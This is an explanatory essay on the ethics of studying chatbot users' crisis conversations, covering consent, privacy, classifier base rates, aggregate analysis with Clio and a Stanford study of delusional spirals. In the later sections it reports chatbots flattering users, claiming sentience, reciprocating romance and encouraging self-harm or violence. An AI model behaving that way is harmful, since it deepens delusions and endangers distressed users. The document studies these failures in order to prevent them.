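# Research ethics of studying vulnerable users' real AI conversations for safety purposes

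## The conversations, the people in them and the ethical questions they raise

People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes show signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis, mania or intent to harm others, and the companies that run the chatbots store what these users write. Safety researchers study these exchanges, called crisis conversations, to find where the models respond badly and correct them. The ethics of this research draws on rules that doctors and social scientists developed for experiments and interviews, which only partly fit stored chats.

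An invented case shows who is involved. At two in the morning, a 23-year-old man tells a chatbot that he intends to kill himself after his sister's wedding. He writes about his sister's drinking, a former girlfriend, whom he names, and the manager who has just given him a final warning. The chatbot offers a helpline number and keeps talking. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, flags the exchange as a suicide risk and puts it in a queue. Three weeks later, a clinical psychologist hired by the company opens it, with the account name removed, to judge the quality of the chatbot's replies. She marks two of them as poor, but does not know whether the man is alive.

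The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to read and cannot keep up. One reader, Sarah, compared the work to reading people's diaries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Daily Aus's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put these groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

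The man wanted an answer, or company, that night. The chatbot company holds his conversation log (the stored text of his exchanges and any attached account data) and has several reasons to look at it, including preventing his death and protecting itself in court. The psychologist is a safety researcher with duties to both her employer and her profession. An outside academic might want the same log and could publish findings that the company would rather keep private. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 19 people, provided by the users themselves or their family members.

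The log also includes people such as the sister, the former girlfriend and the manager, who did not consent and do not know it exists. Relatives may also want to read a log themselves. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. After a death like hers, the log may be the only record of what the person was going through, and the family's wish to understand may conflict with the dead person's choice not to tell them. One of the 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have decided to share that log.

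### Four uses of the same text

What anyone may do with the man's conversation depends a good deal on why they open it. Live moderation happens while it can still make a difference to him. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff then read it with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company tries to finish its human review in under an hour for adults who have nominated a friend or relative to alert. A moderator needs to be able to trace the conversation to an account, because a warning can't help unless it identifies someone. The justification for the intrusion is that this user, or someone he threatens, may be in danger now.

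The psychologist is doing product improvement, which comes later. Her scores may change how the chatbot answers the next person, but nothing she writes will reach the man. OpenAI says it measures risk with tools that include data from real conversations, then retrains the model, changes the product and measures again. The norms for this work come mostly from the contract users accept when they sign up and the company's own rules about who may see what.

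Ethics boards use "research" to mean work that aims at knowledge that applies beyond one product. Moore and colleagues applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages to describe how delusional exchanges develop, including how often chatbots present themselves as sentient and how they respond when a user mentions suicide. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people at a US institution, approved the study. The results are public, so other researchers can check them and other companies can use them. Publication also means that more people learn something about the 19 users whose conversations were studied.

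Engineers can train a model on conversations without anyone reading them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the text. *DIAL* (2025) used real conversations with a mental health chatbot to train simulated users that developers can use to test other systems. When they first joined, the people in those conversations had opted in to research on their de-identified data. The particular worry with training is permanence, because deleting the man's log next month would not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

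What people type to an AI in private can shape published research indirectly. Transluce, an independent evaluator, received anonymized insights from OpenAI and Anthropic into how real users seek mental health support. It used them to make the simulated users more realistic in its evaluation of 77 model variants, published in August 2026.

### Consent and the Belmont principles

*The Belmont Report* (1979), by a US national commission, distinguishes research from practice by their aims. Practice serves the well-being of a particular patient or client, while research tests a hypothesis or otherwise contributes to "generalizable knowledge". Live moderation loosely resembles practice, and the study by Moore and colleagues is plainly research. The psychologist's scoring fits neither description well, because it doesn't help the man and is meant to fix one company's product. If the company publishes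 the findings, the scoring starts to look like research. The commission advised that any activity with an element of research should go to review, but it had doctors and behavioural scientists in mind.

The commission set out three principles, which still underlie the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. One of them, respect for persons, requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions and to protect those whose capacity to do so is reduced. These requirements can conflict. In the man's case, researchers have reason to ask for his consent, but also to doubt any answer he gives at two in the morning, when his capacity to decide may be reduced.

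Researchers usually honour the principle through informed consent, which is agreement by someone who understands what the researchers will do, is able to decide and is free to refuse. The commission broke consent down into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and it thought research required fuller disclosure than treatment does. Patients accept risk to get care, whereas research volunteers accept it to add to other people's knowledge, so volunteers should be told enough to decide whether that is worth doing.

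Stored chats pose a difficulty because nobody recruited the people in them as volunteers. Reading the man's log to grade the chatbot is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the person supplied it for. Sometimes people have consented to such use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reanalysed de-identified companion-chatbot transcripts from an earlier study whose participants had agreed to research use. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which tested how models handle mental health crises, instead used public datasets that their providers had de-identified or anonymized. It classed the work as outside human-subjects research and informed consent as not applicable. The people who wrote the messages in the two studies may have disclosed equally painful things.

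Both studies rely on de-identification, which means removing or altering details so that a text no longer readily identifies a person. *DIAL* used scripts to find and delete names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers. Such a script would delete the former girlfriend's name from the man's log but probably leave the mentions of the wedding, the drinking and the final warning.

Beneficence, the second principle, has two rules: do no harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. The commission saw that these rules can conflict, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and learning it may expose people to risk. The same conflict arises with crisis conversations. If a company never looks at how its chatbot talks to suicidal users, nobody there reads those users' conversations, but the bad replies also go uncorrected.

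Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission had in mind the Tuskegee syphilis study, which followed poor, rural Black men with untreated disease and denied them effective treatment long after it became generally available. It warned against choosing subjects because they are easily available or because illness makes them easy to manipulate. Crisis logs are easily available to the company because they are already on its servers. The commission preferred that researchers recruit less burdened people first, but it made an exception for research directly related to the condition of the group involved. That exception clearly covers research on how chatbots answer suicidal people, but not research that uses the same logs to make a chatbot more engaging.

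### Contextual integrity

The Belmont principles leave open what kind of privacy the user had to begin with, a question that matters a great deal for chats. In an example from the privacy section of *Bit by Bit*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor but would mind very much if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases. Contextual integrity, a theory by the information scientist and philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains the difference. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared, and violates privacy otherwise.

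*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (for example, in confidence, with consent, or because the law requires it). The man is the sender, and he and three other people are the subjects. The information is a plan to die, mixed with family history. As far as he could tell, the recipient was a machine, but three weeks later it is a psychologist. The transmission principle is less clear, because he may have thought he was speaking in confidence, while the company may think he was using a product under contract.

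Norms also apply to text that anyone can read. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studied people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots for support. It analysed public Reddit posts without seeking the posters' consent. It acknowledged that some of them may have been writing only for their peers, and it reworded their posts instead of quoting them. Users have more reason to expect a small audience in a private chat.

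For Nissenbaum, a broken norm counts against a new practice but does not by itself rule it out. She then compares the interests of the people affected, the ethical and political values at stake, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, her main example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medical care. Yet the same reasoning can support passing information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, to contain a disease. Both points apply to chatbots. Users who learn that staff read crisis conversations may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them have told nobody else. But a pattern of dangerous replies may be very hard to find without pooling many people's conversations.

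The difficulty in applying contextual integrity here is deciding what setting a chatbot conversation belongs to. It resembles therapy, a diary and a search engine in some ways, and the norms for those differ widely. Critics of the theory argue more generally that norms are contested, especially where practices change fast. Nissenbaum concedes that many new data practices have no obvious precedent, and suggests mapping the flow of information and then directly assessing the interests, values and purposes involved. She has also come to think that the theory may need a sixth parameter, for how information is used. Crisis conversations are a good reason to add it, because the company had the man's text from the start, and a moderator can use the same file to try to save his life while an engineer uses it to assemble training data.

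### Who counts as vulnerable

Research ethics policies give vulnerable people extra protection but differ on who counts as vulnerable. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that 72 identified vulnerable groups, such as children or prisoners, while only ten tried to define vulnerability. When the documents gave reasons, 65 cited problems with consent, 30 a higher risk of harm and 12 some form of injustice.

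Lists of vulnerable groups are of limited use for chat logs, because nobody has screened the users. It makes more sense to ask what could go wrong for a particular person. The user may be young, or illness, panic or exhaustion may have impaired their judgement. They may depend on the service so much that being free to stop using it gives them little real choice. The Belmont commission regarded a threat to withdraw health services as undue influence, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night may feel a threat to cut them off in much the same way. Even a lucid adult may be vulnerable because they could lose a job, custody of a child or their liberty if somebody works out who wrote the text.

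Most of these conditions come and go. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a model, associated with the bioethicist Florencia Luna, in which vulnerability comes in layers. Some layers have internal sources, such as age or illness, and others come from policies or discrimination. Each layer raises the risk of harm in a given context, and particular triggers turn that risk into harm. On this view, the man may be highly vulnerable at two in the morning and a competent adult by Thursday, able to let the company use his log or to object that it should not have opened it.

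The psychologist cannot see any of this about the user, who might be 15 and have lied about his age, or might be a novelist trying out a scene. Taking special care with vulnerable users therefore requires identifying them, which means having a person or a program go through what they wrote. Excluding them from research can also harm them. Grigis and colleagues note that early guidelines restricted the enrolment of vulnerable people in clinical research so strictly that those people were left without care options.

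How did the man's conversation get from his phone to the psychologist, and who else could have received it? Did he agree to anything that amounted to consent, and was he able to consent that night? Would an ethics board have had any say over her reading, or only over the academic's? What do the terms of service and health-data law permit? Could someone still recognise him or his sister after the names are removed? What does a reader owe him on finding the plan three weeks late? Is the gain in safety large enough, and hard enough to get by other means, to justify routine access, meaning standing permission to read or analyse such conversations without individual consent or case-by-case review?

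## How crisis conversations are found and reach researchers

Researchers can study crisis conversations by having staff read flagged chats, as the psychologist did with the man's. They can also use machine-written summaries of millions of chats, logs that users hand over, paid panels, and collections that anyone can download. These methods differ a good deal in how much another person reads and in what the user knows about it.

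### Staff and clinicians who read flagged chats

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else go to a small team trained on the company's usage policies. The team can ban the account, and may refer the case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time of publication, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

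Users who have nominated a friend or relative to alert get some notice that their chat may be reviewed. When the software detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user, before anyone reviews the chat, that OpenAI may notify this person. Because the message is about the friend or relative, a frightened user may not realise that a stranger is about to read the chat. The man in the example had nominated nobody, and nobody told him that a psychologist had opened his log.

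OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about signs of risk in earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can answer later requests more carefully. For example, a question about medication doses is more worrying if the same person wrote about wanting to die the day before. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about a person's state of mind. They also condense the most sensitive part of a log into a few lines.

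OpenAI also works with a network of nearly 300 outside physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom helped with the changes to ChatGPT that it announced in October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from different models. OpenAI did not say whether any of this text came from users' own chats. If it did, one reader per chat would hardly be enough, because the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

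### The base-rate problem

Crisis conversations are rare, so they are hard to find without also opening the conversations of people who are not in crisis. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are in crisis, matching OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also, for illustration, that its classifier flags 90% of the users who are in crisis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of those who are not (its specificity).

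| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not in crisis | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are in crisis. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of users who are not in crisis, but there are so many of these users that the false alarms far outnumber the real cases. Those wrongly flagged might include novelists, nurses and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. A reviewer can often tell them from people in crisis only by reading what they wrote, so finding the 1,350 means opening the conversations of nearly 10,000 others.

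The classifier still spares many people from having their conversations read. A reviewer who opened logs at random would go through about 667 users for each one in crisis, compared with between eight and nine when working from the flags. Raising the classifier's specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and most flagged users would then be in crisis. For psychosis and mania, at OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, the original classifier would do worse, with only about 6% of its flags correct.

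A company can cut false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it flags anyone, but then it misses more people in danger. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The 150 people whom the classifier misses are harder to study. They may be the ones who write in euphemisms or never mention death directly, and a company needs examples of such messages to improve its classifier. But they are among 988,665 unflagged users, so a reviewer picking at random would open the logs of about 6,600 people to find one. Checking for missed cases therefore exposes conversations that the classifier gave no reason to read.

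Even to count crises accurately, somebody has to read a sample of the flagged chats, and preferably some of the unflagged ones. In the example, a company that only counted flags would report that 1.1% of users were in crisis, over seven times the true figure.

### Clio and aggregate analysis

In aggregate analysis, software gives researchers counts and summaries instead of individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool of this kind that Anthropic built to study its users' conversations with Claude.

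Suppose the man had been talking to Claude and his chat was in the sample. Clio first has a model answer set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants or which language he is writing in. The model has instructions to leave out private details from these answers, called facets, so for the man it might write that the user discussed a plan to end his life and trouble in his family. Clio then turns the facet into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, possibly thousands, by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres.

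Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each cluster it keeps, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private information. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group. Clio then arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from broad headings to narrower ones. Most analysts see only titles, descriptions and numbers.

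Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. They also gave Clio nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% of them into the right broad category. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful topics. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

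People still had to read some real chats to find out whether Clio worked. Raters compared the model's summaries with 200 conversations, shown without account details. Half the conversations were chosen at random and half had triggered Anthropic's safety software. The summaries were accurate 96% of the time. Most errors came from long conversations that covered several subjects, and many conversations with people in distress are like this.

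Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised chats. It published the paper partly to let the public know the tool exists. A user who has read neither the policy nor the paper has little reason to suspect that a model has summarised his conversation for researchers.

### Anthropic's studies of emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to study what it called affective conversations, in which people talk to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. It started with about 4.5 million chats from two weeks in April 2025, removed requests to produce content such as stories and blog posts, and kept 131,484 affective conversations (2.9%). Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all chats. Claude resisted what the user said or asked for in under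 10% of supportive conversations, and in counselling it often did so when people said they intended to hurt themselves.

The study also found that users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of a conversation, but this is weak evidence about people in crisis. The instructions in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) direct the model to judge the emotion expressed and ignore the subject, with "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. A suicidal user who grew calm after deciding to end his life could therefore count as an improvement.

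To check Claude's labels, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had opted in to providing data, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. The three agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Unlike the people whose chats Clio summarised, these users had at least taken some action to share their conversations.

Anthropic chose not to study delusions or extreme patterns of use, saying that delusions needed a separate study. It also examined single conversations rather than following users over time. The 2.9% figure therefore describes ordinary emotional use and provides very little evidence about how often people are in crisis or what happens to them.

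A successor, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic wrote artificial training scenarios based on the patterns it found, then tested new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared those conversations by clicking the thumbs up or thumbs down button, which sends the chat to Anthropic. Clicking is deliberate, but someone complaining about one bad answer may not expect the company to test later models on the conversation.

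*Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers some of what the emotional-use study left out. It examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100, and 0.048% contained evidence that a distortion had actually happened. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential. Harm can easily go undetected in the text alone, since people who come to believe something false may stop typing and act on it.

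Outside researchers have begun to use the same tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw the results from Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights, but not the conversations themselves. Their agreements let them publish their findings even if Anthropic disliked them.

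None of the three studies was about people in crisis, but the pilot revealed a problem that could affect a study of them using the same method. Claude answers the researcher's question about every conversation, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which are hard to spot because nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The cluster descriptions also sometimes overstate safety issues. A researcher who asked what was psychologically worrying about each chat could therefore get an alarming report about ordinary people.

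### Why size thresholds hide the gravest cases

Clio discards clusters below a minimum size to protect people whose conversations are unusual, which makes it a poor tool for finding unusual harm. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. If a chatbot persuaded 30 people in a sample of a million to stop taking their antipsychotic medication, and those 30 chats formed a cluster, Clio would discard it under that minimum. More likely, k-means would put the chats in a much larger cluster about the side effects of medicines, and a description written from a sample of that cluster might not mention the 30 chats.

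A larger sample of ten million conversations might contain 300 of this kind, enough to pass the threshold, and would cost about $5,000 to analyze at the 2024 price. But Clio would not detect a single death at any sample size, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a rare but very serious event, such as one example of extreme misuse.

Harm that builds up over months is also easy to miss. The 19 people in the Stanford-led study of delusional chats averaged about 250 conversations each. A random sample would probably include one or two from any given user, and each might look odd but harmless. Even if an analyst had all of their conversations, the group would be too small to meet a minimum of 20 accounts.

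Researchers can use a classifier to pick out worrying conversations and then count them, which is roughly how they can measure a rate as low as 0.076%. They will know how many there are, but may still be unable to read the worst ones.

When Anthropic staff use Clio to look for people who break the company's rules, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised employees can then read the flagged conversations. The cases Tamkin and colleagues report involved spam, sexual content and the resale of access to Claude. The same setup could find users in crisis, but aggregation would then no longer prevent staff from reading their conversations.

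The pressure to protect privacy may make the ordinary version even less able to detect rare crises. Outside experts tested the data from the 2026 pilot and failed to identify any users, but Anthropic still decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies. That is sensible for data that anyone can download, but it means outside researchers will find it harder than the company's own staff to learn about rare crises.

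### The Stanford-led study of delusional spirals

Data donation avoids much of this, because people choose to hand over their own logs. The most detailed example is the Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues of delusional exchanges.

The project behind the public site SPIRALS ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. It advertised the survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Respondents could describe what had happened and upload their chat logs, and every question was optional. The site still presents transcripts as optional for participants.

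Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people emotionally harmed by AI. With each person's consent, the organisation had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs. Journalists had also referred some participants after investigating their stories, and several had already appeared in prominent news coverage.

Moore and colleagues kept 19 logs, covering 4,761 conversations. They excluded eight non-English logs, files that were hard to process, and logs with no sign of delusions. About 81% of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 12% were with its successor, GPT-5. The only four participants who gave their age and sex were three men and one woman, aged between 30 and 55.

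The team included a psychiatrist, psychologists and computer scientists. They read through the logs and wrote 53 codes, which are labels for things a user or chatbot does in a message, then reduced them to 28 over several rounds of discussion and testing. One code marks messages in which the chatbot tells users that other people admire them.

The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model made by Google. For each code, Gemini read a message with the three before it and scored how well the code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least seven, but the researchers required a nine for those concerning harm, to reduce false alarms. Text that people had donated to a university was therefore also processed by another AI company's model, after identifying details were removed.

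To check the labels, members of the team rated 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and Gemini gave the same answer as the majority 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between codes. For the code that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its own abilities, kappa between Gemini and the humans was only 0.08.

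Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. The 85% precision for suicidal messages is much higher than the 12% in the base-rate example, even though such messages were rare in these logs too. The strict cutoff probably helped. But the researchers read only the messages Gemini had flagged, so the number of suicidal messages it missed is unknown. False alarms also add up over a long log. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, about 1% of people who send 100 harmless messages will have one flagged.

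### What the logs contained

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, according to Moore and colleagues, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had just said, praised it and called it enormously important. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and misunderstood whether it was sentient. Fifteen expressed romantic interest in it. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

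Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to become romantic. The study can't distinguish between the two.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The last figure represents only about seven of 69 suicidal messages, so it could easily be quite different in another group. Chatbots responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3%. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then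 take revenge with her at his side.

That exchange would not have appeared in an aggregate report, and a company's test team might not have thought of it. The full logs also let the researchers follow how a delusion developed. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Anthropic's emotional-use study first filtered out requests for stories, so it would probably have excluded the beginning of a case like this.

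The study has serious limits as a guide to what chatbots usually do. The participants came forward, or relatives did so for them, because something had gone badly wrong. People who had similar conversations without harm had no reason to answer the survey, and neither did people who still believed what the chatbot had told them. The researchers had no official diagnoses or clinical outcomes, and some chat logs were incomplete. They say their codes describe these 19 cases and should not be used to diagnose a delusional conversation.

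OpenAI and Google gave the project credits for using their models, and OpenAI also made a gift. The connection to OpenAI matters because most of the conversations were with its chatbot, although the findings are hardly flattering to the company. Academics need a lot of computing to study very large logs, and the companies whose products they are examining are an obvious source.

Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because these might contain early warning signs. That would fill the largest gap in their own sample but bring in people who never volunteered. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes the team's proposal for chatbot filters that would flag dangerous conversations. The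 researchers accept that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

Interviews can supply some of what logs leave out. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had begun with practical tasks and gradually moved to emotional support or joint work on grand theories. They described losing sleep and money and damaging their relationships, which a chat log may not record. Participants can also choose what to tell an interviewer, whereas a donated log contains everything they typed. But they are recalling the experience after it ended, and the interviews leave out anyone who died or is still deluded.

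### Linking logs to treatment records

Researchers cannot determine from a log whether the chatbot made someone ill. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it might worsen or hasten an illness that was already developing.

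UCSF psychiatrists treated a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself that a chatbot could help her reach. Her chat logs showed the chatbot telling her that she was not crazy, but also warning her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible. She had gone several days with little sleep, was taking prescribed stimulants and had a tendency towards magical thinking. A reader with only the logs might well have blamed the chatbot for everything.

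López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that UCSF and Stanford plan to study the logs of patients with mental illness alongside their psychiatric histories and treatment records. When the study was announced, it was due to start later that year. The researchers hope to learn which signs appear in a log when someone is in an acute crisis. Companies might then use those signs to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents.

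Dated treatment records could show whether symptoms began before or after the heavy chatbot use, which neither the Stanford logs nor Clio can do reliably. They could also show whether a person whose messages looked alarming was actually ill. Researchers need that information to build a classifier that detects illness and not just alarming language. But they would also learn far more about each patient. Somebody has to match each log to the right medical record, so the log can't be anonymous at that stage. The combined file would hold what the patient told a doctor alongside what they told a chatbot, possibly because they did not want to tell the doctor. Sarma notes that patients sometimes worry about being judged for what they discuss with AI.

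### Paid panels and public collections

Researchers can also pay people to hand over their chats or to use a chatbot while a program records the conversation. Panel members know that someone is collecting their text and have agreed to share what researchers see. Rarity is again the main problem. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a panel of 2,000 would include about three people in suicidal crisis in a given week. Researchers could recruit people because they are in distress, but would then be offering money for painful disclosures to people who may badly need the money. People who expect a researcher to read their chats may also leave out things they would otherwise tell only a chatbot.

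Public collections contain chats that people wrote for other reasons. WildChat's creators gathered about a million conversations by offering free use of OpenAI's models through a public website in return for permission to collect the chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection from a site where people compare chatbots. Anyone can download them, so nobody can know who has read a particular conversation. The users are also unusual. When Tamkin and colleagues compared the collections with Claude's traffic, they found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test a model's limits in LMSYS. A suicidal message in either might be a real cry for help or a test of the chatbot.

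Shared chat links can become another public collection. Someone might create a link to show a conversation to one friend, and a researcher might later find it online. The user chose to share the chat with a particular person for a particular reason, so researchers would be wrong to treat the link as permission to study it.

These public chats also support the more private methods. Anthropic's staff labelled WildChat conversations by hand while developing the emotional-use study. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic had the outside researchers try their questions on WildChat first because they could check the answers against the original text. Claude users' conversations could go unread by humans partly because researchers were reading WildChat users' conversations. WildChat's users had agreed to the collection, but someone who wrote to a free chatbot about wanting to die probably did not expect several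 research teams to read the conversation years later.

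## Whether people in crisis have consented to being studied

WildChat's users accepted a notice about data collection before they typed anything, and users of ChatGPT and Claude accepted terms of service that include the company's privacy policy. All of them agreed in one sense, but informed consent is a higher standard. It requires that people are told the relevant facts, understand them, have the capacity to decide, and agree voluntarily.

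### Accepting terms before a crisis and during one

Suppose the man who wrote about his sister's wedding had opened his account eight months earlier, to get help with job applications. He was well then and could have used another chatbot or none, so there is little reason to doubt his capacity to consent or his freedom to refuse. But he knew little about how his conversations might be used. Terms of service tend to describe data use in broad phrases such as "improving the service", which may cover a psychologist reading about his sister's drinking, though few people would guess it. Even if he had read every word, he would have been thinking about cover letters, because he had not yet written anything he would mind a stranger seeing.

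Suppose a man opens an account at two in the morning, minutes before typing that he wants to die. He has a much better idea of what he is about to disclose than if he had signed up before the crisis, but he is very unlikely to read the terms first. He is also less free to refuse them, because refusing would mean losing the only company he has at that hour.

The capacity of someone in crisis to consent is hard to judge. Suicidal thoughts do not by themselves make someone incapable of deciding who may read their messages, and treating every suicidal person as incompetent would be insulting and wrong. But panic, alcohol, mania or several nights without sleep can temporarily take that ability away. Psychosis adds another difficulty, because someone who believes, like the users in the Stanford-led study, that he is confiding in a conscious being is mistaken about who receives his words, which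 is the main thing a consent form would have to explain.

Even people who are calm often have a poor understanding of how companies use their AI conversations. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (2026), surveyed 157 US adults, of whom about 90% had used ChatGPT. Respondents averaged 6.68 out of 8 on a quiz about AI, yet 48.4% were unfamiliar with the privacy policies of language models and only 8.9% were very familiar. Fewer than half knew that companies use what people type to train future models. Since many people who do well on an AI quiz don't know this, a company can hardly assume that a frightened user does.

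### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

These problems arose at Crisis Text Line years before they arose with chatbots. The US non-profit, which began in 2013, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors by text message. By January 2018 its volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people. The records are much like crisis conversations with a chatbot, except that a human wrote the replies.

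*Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-month pilot in 2016 and 2017 that opened these records to academics. A 15-person data ethics committee, chaired by the organisation's chief data scientist, wrote the rules and helped choose the projects. More than 100 teams applied, and 20 were accepted. One project looked for the language that abused young people use when they seek help, and another mapped demand for the service across Montana.

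To protect privacy in the pilot, Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses and social media handles, and blurred other details that might identify someone, such as the name of a university. Each team worked on a remote machine that blocked copying and exporting. Every project needed IRB approval, and none could be run for profit.

Consent got much less attention. The guiding principle was to inform users "in an unobtrusive way" that selected researchers received anonymised data. In practice, the service sent a link to its terms before each conversation, and the terms mentioned sharing information with universities. This was some disclosure, but people texting a crisis line have other things on their minds and can easily miss an unobtrusive notice.

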